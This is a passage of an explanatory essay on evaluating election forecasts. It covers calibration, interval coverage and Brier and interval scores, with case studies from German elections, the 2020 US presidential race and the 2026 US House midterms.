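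*The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* (Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,934 people just before the first round of the 2022 French presidential election. Some saw no forecast, and the rest saw *The Economist*'s forecast as vote shares, as probabilities of reaching the second round, in words, or in some combination of these. People who saw no forecast tended to overestimate the candidates' vote shares. Seeing the projected shares lowered estimates of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost 5 points, and seeing only the probabilities raised them by about as much. When people saw both, the effects cancelled out.

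Respondents also had to name the two candidates who would reach the second round. Both numerical formats improved those answers, and showing both together helped most. The verbal descriptions had little effect. Probabilities help readers identify likely winners but mislead them about vote shares, so a report for the general public should print both probabilities and vote shares, clearly labelled.

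Yang and colleagues ran a forecasting website during the 2022 American midterms and used it to test four ways of displaying forecasts on 1,327 people in 15 states. One display showed 100 dots, each standing for a possible result, and another showed an interval for each candidate. The displays heightened emotions, increased trust in the forecast and slightly increased people's stated intention to take part in the election. The intervals had the strongest effects on nearly all measures. In earlier interviews, 12 of 13 people had mistaken symbols such as dots for real things such as votes, districts or polls, so the team added a label to explain them. The team declined to recommend any of the four displays because their effects on emotions and trust might change how people vote and so alter the result.

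### A complete report

Readers can interpret a posterior properly only if the analyst states how it was derived. For the 2013 Forsa example, the necessary information fits in a short table.

| | Forsa poll, September 2013 |
|---|---|
| Date | Nowcast, with no allowance for changes before election day |
| Polls used | One poll, 1,995 respondents, published on 20 September |
| Model | Multinomial sampling error; no house effects or shared bias |
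| Prior | Dirichlet with α = 1/2 for each of eight categories |
| Summary | Posterior means: Union 39.9%, FDP 5.0% |
| Intervals | Equal-tailed, 95% for each party separately: Union 37.8% to 42.1%, FDP 4.1% to 6.0% |
| Event | Majority of seats for the Union and the FDP: 26% (10,000 draws, simulation error 0.4 points) |

The row for the model is the most important one to include in a published forecast. A reader who knows that German polls have missed the Union's share by about 3 points on average can use it to see that the intervals are too narrow and that the 26% figure assumes the polls are unbiased.

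## Whether published intervals contained the results

Forecasts are well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The corresponding test for intervals is coverage, the fraction that contain the result. A forecaster's 90% intervals should miss the result one time in ten. Ebanks and colleagues point out that a model whose favourites never lose is underconfident, because it should have given them higher chances.

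Intervals can achieve good coverage just by being wide. A forecast that the Democrats will win between 0 and 435 seats in the US House of Representatives is always correct, but it is useless. The interval score therefore penalises width as well as misses. For a 90% interval, the score is the width plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside the interval, and lower scores are better.

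### The Brier score

The Brier score does the same job for probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, the score is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters average the score over many events, and again lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

If the true chance of the event is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

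The first term on the right is the penalty for stating the wrong probability. It is zero only if p equals q, so on average nobody gains by exaggerating. Even a perfect forecaster can't avoid the second term, which is 0.21 for events with a true chance of 70%. A score of 0 requires complete certainty and no mistakes, so Morris (2026) is wrong to write, in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, that perfectly calibrated forecasts would score 0.

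Scoring forecasts on a single event removes the protection against exaggeration. If the event happens, the score is (1 − p)², so the forecaster who gave the highest probability gets the best score. Suppose a party's true chance is 84%, and one forecaster says 84% while another says 98%. The second has the worse expected score (0.154 against 0.134) but will have the better actual score in 84% of elections.

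### Fifty states, one national error

The 50 state results in an American presidential election are a weaker test of a model's intervals than 50 independent results would be, because the states share much of their error. In this example, the model's uncertainty estimates are exactly right, and half the variance of each state's error comes from a national error that is the same in every state.

| Size of the national error | States where the 90% interval contains the result |
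|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 1 standard deviation | 91% |
| 2 standard deviations | 63% |

Over many elections, 90% intervals contain the result 90% of the time on average, as they should. In any single year, their coverage depends mostly on the size of the national error. In 2008, Lock and Gelman's 95% intervals contained the result in 49 of 50 states, helped by a national forecast that was almost exactly right, which they attributed to luck.

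The number of elections matters more than the number of states, and ten midterms take 40 years. If a forecaster's "90%" intervals contain the result only 75% of the time, there is still a 24% chance that at least nine out of ten will contain it. Extreme probabilities are even harder to check. A forecaster who says 99% when the true chance is 95% has a 60% chance of getting through ten elections without a miss.

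Modellers can get many more tests by forecasting past elections using only earlier data, as Ebanks and colleagues do for their ElectIt model. But modellers already know the old results when they design the model, so the tests probably overstate how well it performs.

Expert ratings have the same problem. *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats* (Morris and Marriner, 2026) checks three groups of experts' final ratings against the results of the midterms from 2010 to 2022. In the Cook Political Report's House ratings, the president's party won about 86% of the seats rated as leaning its way, 40% of the toss-ups and less than 2% of the seats rated as leaning towards the opposition. These percentages cover many seats but only four elections, and the president's party lost House seats in all four. The 40% may therefore reflect four bad years for the president's party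 rather than a lasting feature of the ratings.

### Germany in 2017

Stoetzer and colleagues published their final forecast two days before the German election. The table compares their 5/6 intervals with the official results.

| | Forecast | 5/6 interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 36.2% | 30.7% to 41.5% | 32.9% |
| SPD | 22.1% | 19.8% to 24.2% | 20.5% |
| AfD | 9.8% | 7.4% to 12.5% | 12.6% |
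| FDP | 9.2% | 7.2% to 11.4% | 10.7% |
| The Left | 9.2% | 7.2% to 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Greens | 7.8% | 5.9% to 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Others | 5.7% | 3.8% to 7.8% | 5.0% |

Six of the seven intervals contained the result, and the AfD's result fell outside its interval by a tenth of a point. Intervals with 5/6 coverage would contain 5.8 of seven results on average. This is a good result but weak evidence of calibration. If the seven intervals were independent, at least six would contain the result 67% of the time for a calibrated model, and 33% of the time for a model whose intervals had only 70% coverage. The intervals are also not independent, since overestimating the two governing parties meant underestimating others.

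The sizes of the errors contain more information than the count of hits. If the posterior is normal, a 5/6 interval extends 1.38 standard deviations on either side of its centre, so the model's standard deviation for each party can be calculated from the interval's width. The errors divided by these standard deviations have a root mean square of about 0.9, compared with an average of 1 for a calibrated model, so the intervals were about the right width.

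The root mean square error was 1.88 points, and the largest error was 3.3 points, for the CDU/CSU. An interval based only on the sampling error of 2,000 respondents would have run from about 34.1% to 38.3% and excluded the party's result. The interval that Stoetzer and colleagues published was more than twice as wide and contained the result, but a range of almost 11 points for the largest party is too vague to answer many of the questions that readers ask.

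### The United States in 2020

*Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* (Gelman, 2021) reports that *The Economist*'s final forecast gave Joe Biden a 97% chance of winning. The forecast's intervals were 259 to 415 for his electoral votes and 51.5% to 57.3% for his share of the popular vote. These are roughly 95% intervals, because a 3% chance of falling short of 270 electoral votes puts 259 close to the 2.5th percentile.

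Biden won 306 electoral votes and about 52% of the two-party vote. Both results fell within the published intervals but below their centres. The vote share was about one and a half standard deviations below the centre, and a calibrated model should have an error at least that large, in either direction, in about one election in seven.

Gelman's assessment is mixed. The model had allowed for polling errors of roughly 3 points in either direction, which covered the national error of 2 points and larger errors in some states. But he adds that an error of this size was "on the high end of what we were anticipating". The forecast had Biden at 54% in both Michigan and Wisconsin, where he won 51%, and the errors in Florida and North Carolina were similar. Because the errors were so alike, finding that the intervals contained the results in all these states isn't much more evidence than finding it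 in one.

Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than a point each, and losing all three would have left him with 269 electoral votes, one short of a majority. If the polling error had been only slightly larger, he could have lost the election. The forecast's Brier score for the winner, 0.03² or 0.0009, is almost perfect and doesn't reflect how close the result was.

Betting markets did worse on this score. Gelman recalls that they implied a 60% to 70% chance for Biden when forecasts based on polls put it at 80% or 90%. The middle of each range gives a score of 0.12 for the markets and 0.02 for the forecasts. But the bettors had anticipated a close election, and it was much closer than the polls suggested. Some of their doubts concerned things the model left out, such as disputes over postal ballots. We can't tell from a score for one event whether they were too cautious or had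 correctly seen a risk that didn't materialise.

### The House in 2026

On 5 November, Morris, who runs the forecasting site FiftyPlusOne, compared its final forecast with those of its competitors. The table shows the chance that each gave Democrats of winning the House, which they won. Polymarket and Kalshi are betting markets.

| | Chance of a Democratic majority | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 98% | 0.0003 |
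| Silver Bulletin | 96% | 0.0016 |
| Polymarket | 94.5% | 0.003 |
| Kalshi | 94% | 0.004 |
| *The Economist* | 92% to 93% | 0.005 |
| Split Ticket | 92% to 93% | 0.006 |
| VoteHub | 89% | 0.012 |
| Decision Desk HQ | 84% | 0.026 |

FiftyPlusOne graded its own forecast here, though anyone can repeat the arithmetic. Its election-day post had put the chance at 99%, which would have scored even better. The more serious problem is that the ranking only lists the forecasters in order of confidence. Morris calls his model the most accurate on the House, but a site that had put the chance at 100% without using any polls would have beaten it. He concedes that very small differences in modelling could have changed the order.

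He also reports that from August to election day, FiftyPlusOne's forecast of who would control each chamber beat Kalshi's on all 95 days. Each day's forecast was for the same result, so FiftyPlusOne would win every day if it was always more confident in the Democrats and they won. The Senate adds little independent evidence, because the same national error helped Democrats in both chambers.

When Morris wrote, Democrats had won or were on course to win 255 to 260 seats. By 4 December they had 260 and Republicans had 173 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). The other two seats, both in Louisiana, go to runoffs on 12 December (Skinner, 2026, *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats*), so Democrats will finish with 260 to 262.

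The seat intervals did much worse than the probabilities of control. The table includes FiftyPlusOne's *Election forecast* (2026), which introduced the site's model in August, and *House forecast* (2026) from Call the Map, a lesser-known site.

| | Date | Central forecast | Interval | 260 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 3 August | 230 | 211 to 253 (about 90%) | Outside |
| Call the Map | 31 October | 235 | 212 to 261 (80%) | Inside |
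| Focaldata | 3 November | 237 | 225 to 251 (90%) | Outside |

The level for FiftyPlusOne is an estimate based on its median and its 85% chance of a majority, assuming a normal distribution. Its August forecast for the national vote also missed. It predicted a Democratic lead of 7 points, plus or minus 5, and the actual lead was about 13 or 14 points. The central figure in the table is the median for FiftyPlusOne and Call the Map, and the most likely result for Focaldata.

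Focaldata simulated the election 50,000 times and gave Democrats a 99% chance of a majority. A normal curve fitted to the upper half of its interval puts 260 seats 2.7 standard deviations above the centre, so a result at least that high should occur about once in 300 elections. Call the Map gave Democrats an 83% chance, and its Brier score of 0.029 was worse than that of every forecaster in Morris's comparison. Its interval contains 260 seats, but would miss the result if Democrats won both runoffs.

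### Why the two tests disagree

A forecast that gives a very high chance of a majority assigns little probability to a result like 260. For example, suppose three forecasters each have a normal posterior with a median of 240 seats and differ only in their certainty.

| Chance of at least 218 seats | Standard deviation | 90% interval | Brier score for control | Probability of exactly 260 seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
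| 98% | 11 | 222 to 258 | 0.0004 | 0.7% |
| 92.5% | 16 | 214 to 266 | 0.006 | 1.1% |
| 84% | 23 | 203 to 277 | 0.026 | 1.2% |

The forecaster with the best Brier score for control was the only one whose interval missed the result, and it also gave the lowest probability to the number of seats Democrats actually won. The Brier score for control is the same whether Democrats won 218 seats or 260, so it can't penalise a seat distribution that is too narrow on the winning side.

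The interval score, where lower is better, is the interval's width plus a penalty for missing the result. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the size of the miss. Focaldata's interval is 26 seats wide and missed by 9, so it scores 26 + 20 × 9 = 206. Call the Map's distribution implies a 90% interval from about 204 to 267, which contained the result and scores 63. But one election is weak evidence of which forecast is better. If Democrats had won 237 seats, Focaldata would have scored 26 and Call the Map still 63.

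### Scores over many seats

Scoring every race separately is a better way to compare forecasters than ranking them on control of the House, because it tests whether they knew which seats were more winnable. Morris reports that across six measures, FiftyPlusOne ranked second, behind Silver Bulletin, among eight forecasters and the betting markets. However, he was again grading his own model, and some races were still undecided.

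Averaging scores over all 435 districts hides most of the differences between forecasters, because most seats are safe and everyone gets them right. If 65 seats are competitive and a forecaster averages 0.20 on them and nearly 0 on the rest, the overall score is 0.030. One who does no better than a coin toss in the competitive seats scores 0.037 overall. Scores for the competitive seats alone show the gap more clearly.

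A national polling error also affects the scores for individual seats together. *The Democratic Wins No Election Forecaster Expected* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) compared ten forecasts and found more than a dozen House races that Democrats won although every forecaster had rated them as toss-ups or as favouring Republicans. Winning a toss-up isn't a forecasting error, but if errors were independent, both parties would have had surprise wins, and at least some of the ten forecasters should have favoured the winner in each race. In a year like this, a model that leans slightly more Democratic everywhere scores better in almost every close seat, but it would lose that advantage if the polls missed in the other direction next time.

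A forecast can also be exactly right by luck. The blogger smotus, in *Democrats are still likely to flip the House, but it's close*, used fundamentals to predict a Democratic gain of 46 seats and called the figure "wildly out of line with other predictions". Curran (2026), in *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*, counts 258 seats as a gain of 44, so 260 is a gain of exactly 46. With so many forecasts, one was likely to be close to the result, and this method needs a good record over several elections before anyone should prefer it to the polls.

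### Wrong centre or wrong width

Most of the 2026 forecasts of Democratic seats were centred too low. In addition to the forecasts in the table, Morris and Marriner converted three sets of expert ratings into medians of 235, 236 and 241 seats, and ElectIt had a median of 239 in its scenario where the polls were largely correct. On election day, Fisher (2026), in *US midterms 2026*, summarised the forecasts as pointing to about as many seats as the 235 Democrats won in 2018, or perhaps more.

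The error in the seat forecasts came from the national vote, not from converting votes into seats. Fisher reports that FiftyPlusOne and ElectIt both estimated that Democrats needed a lead of about 4 points to win half the seats. In the ElectIt scenario, a lead of 8.2 points gives them 239, so each additional point is worth about five seats. At that rate, their actual lead of 13 or 14 points would give them 264 to 269 seats, slightly more than they won.

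A forecast with the wrong centre can still be well calibrated if its interval is wide enough to allow for the error. ElectIt puts the median error of midterm polls since 1950 at 2 points on the lead, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, or 15 seats. Focaldata's interval implies a standard deviation of only about 8 seats for all sources of error together. Focaldata did include a national polling error, but evidently a small one by historical standards. Its interval was too narrow regardless of the election result.

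The very high chances of a majority are harder to judge. Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026) quotes Morris on election day giving Democrats a 99% chance, because Republicans could keep the House only if the polls missed by more than they ever had. The final polling average had Democrats 8.9 points ahead, as Rothschild notes, so Republicans would have needed a miss of about 5 points. By Morris's later count, Democrats did about 5 points better than the polls. An error of the same size in the other direction would have made control of the House a toss-up.

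With a standard deviation of 3 points, a miss that large against the Democrats has a probability of about 5%, so the polls alone justified a chance of around 95%. FiftyPlusOne also used fundamentals and expert ratings. These can justify a somewhat higher figure only to the extent that they are independent of the polls, and Morris and Marriner acknowledge that the experts read the polls too.

Combining ElectIt's 239 seats with a standard deviation of 15 would have given a 90% interval from 214 to 264, which contains every result still possible. It would also have given a 92% chance of a Democratic majority, with a worse Brier score for control than FiftyPlusOne, Silver Bulletin and both betting markets.
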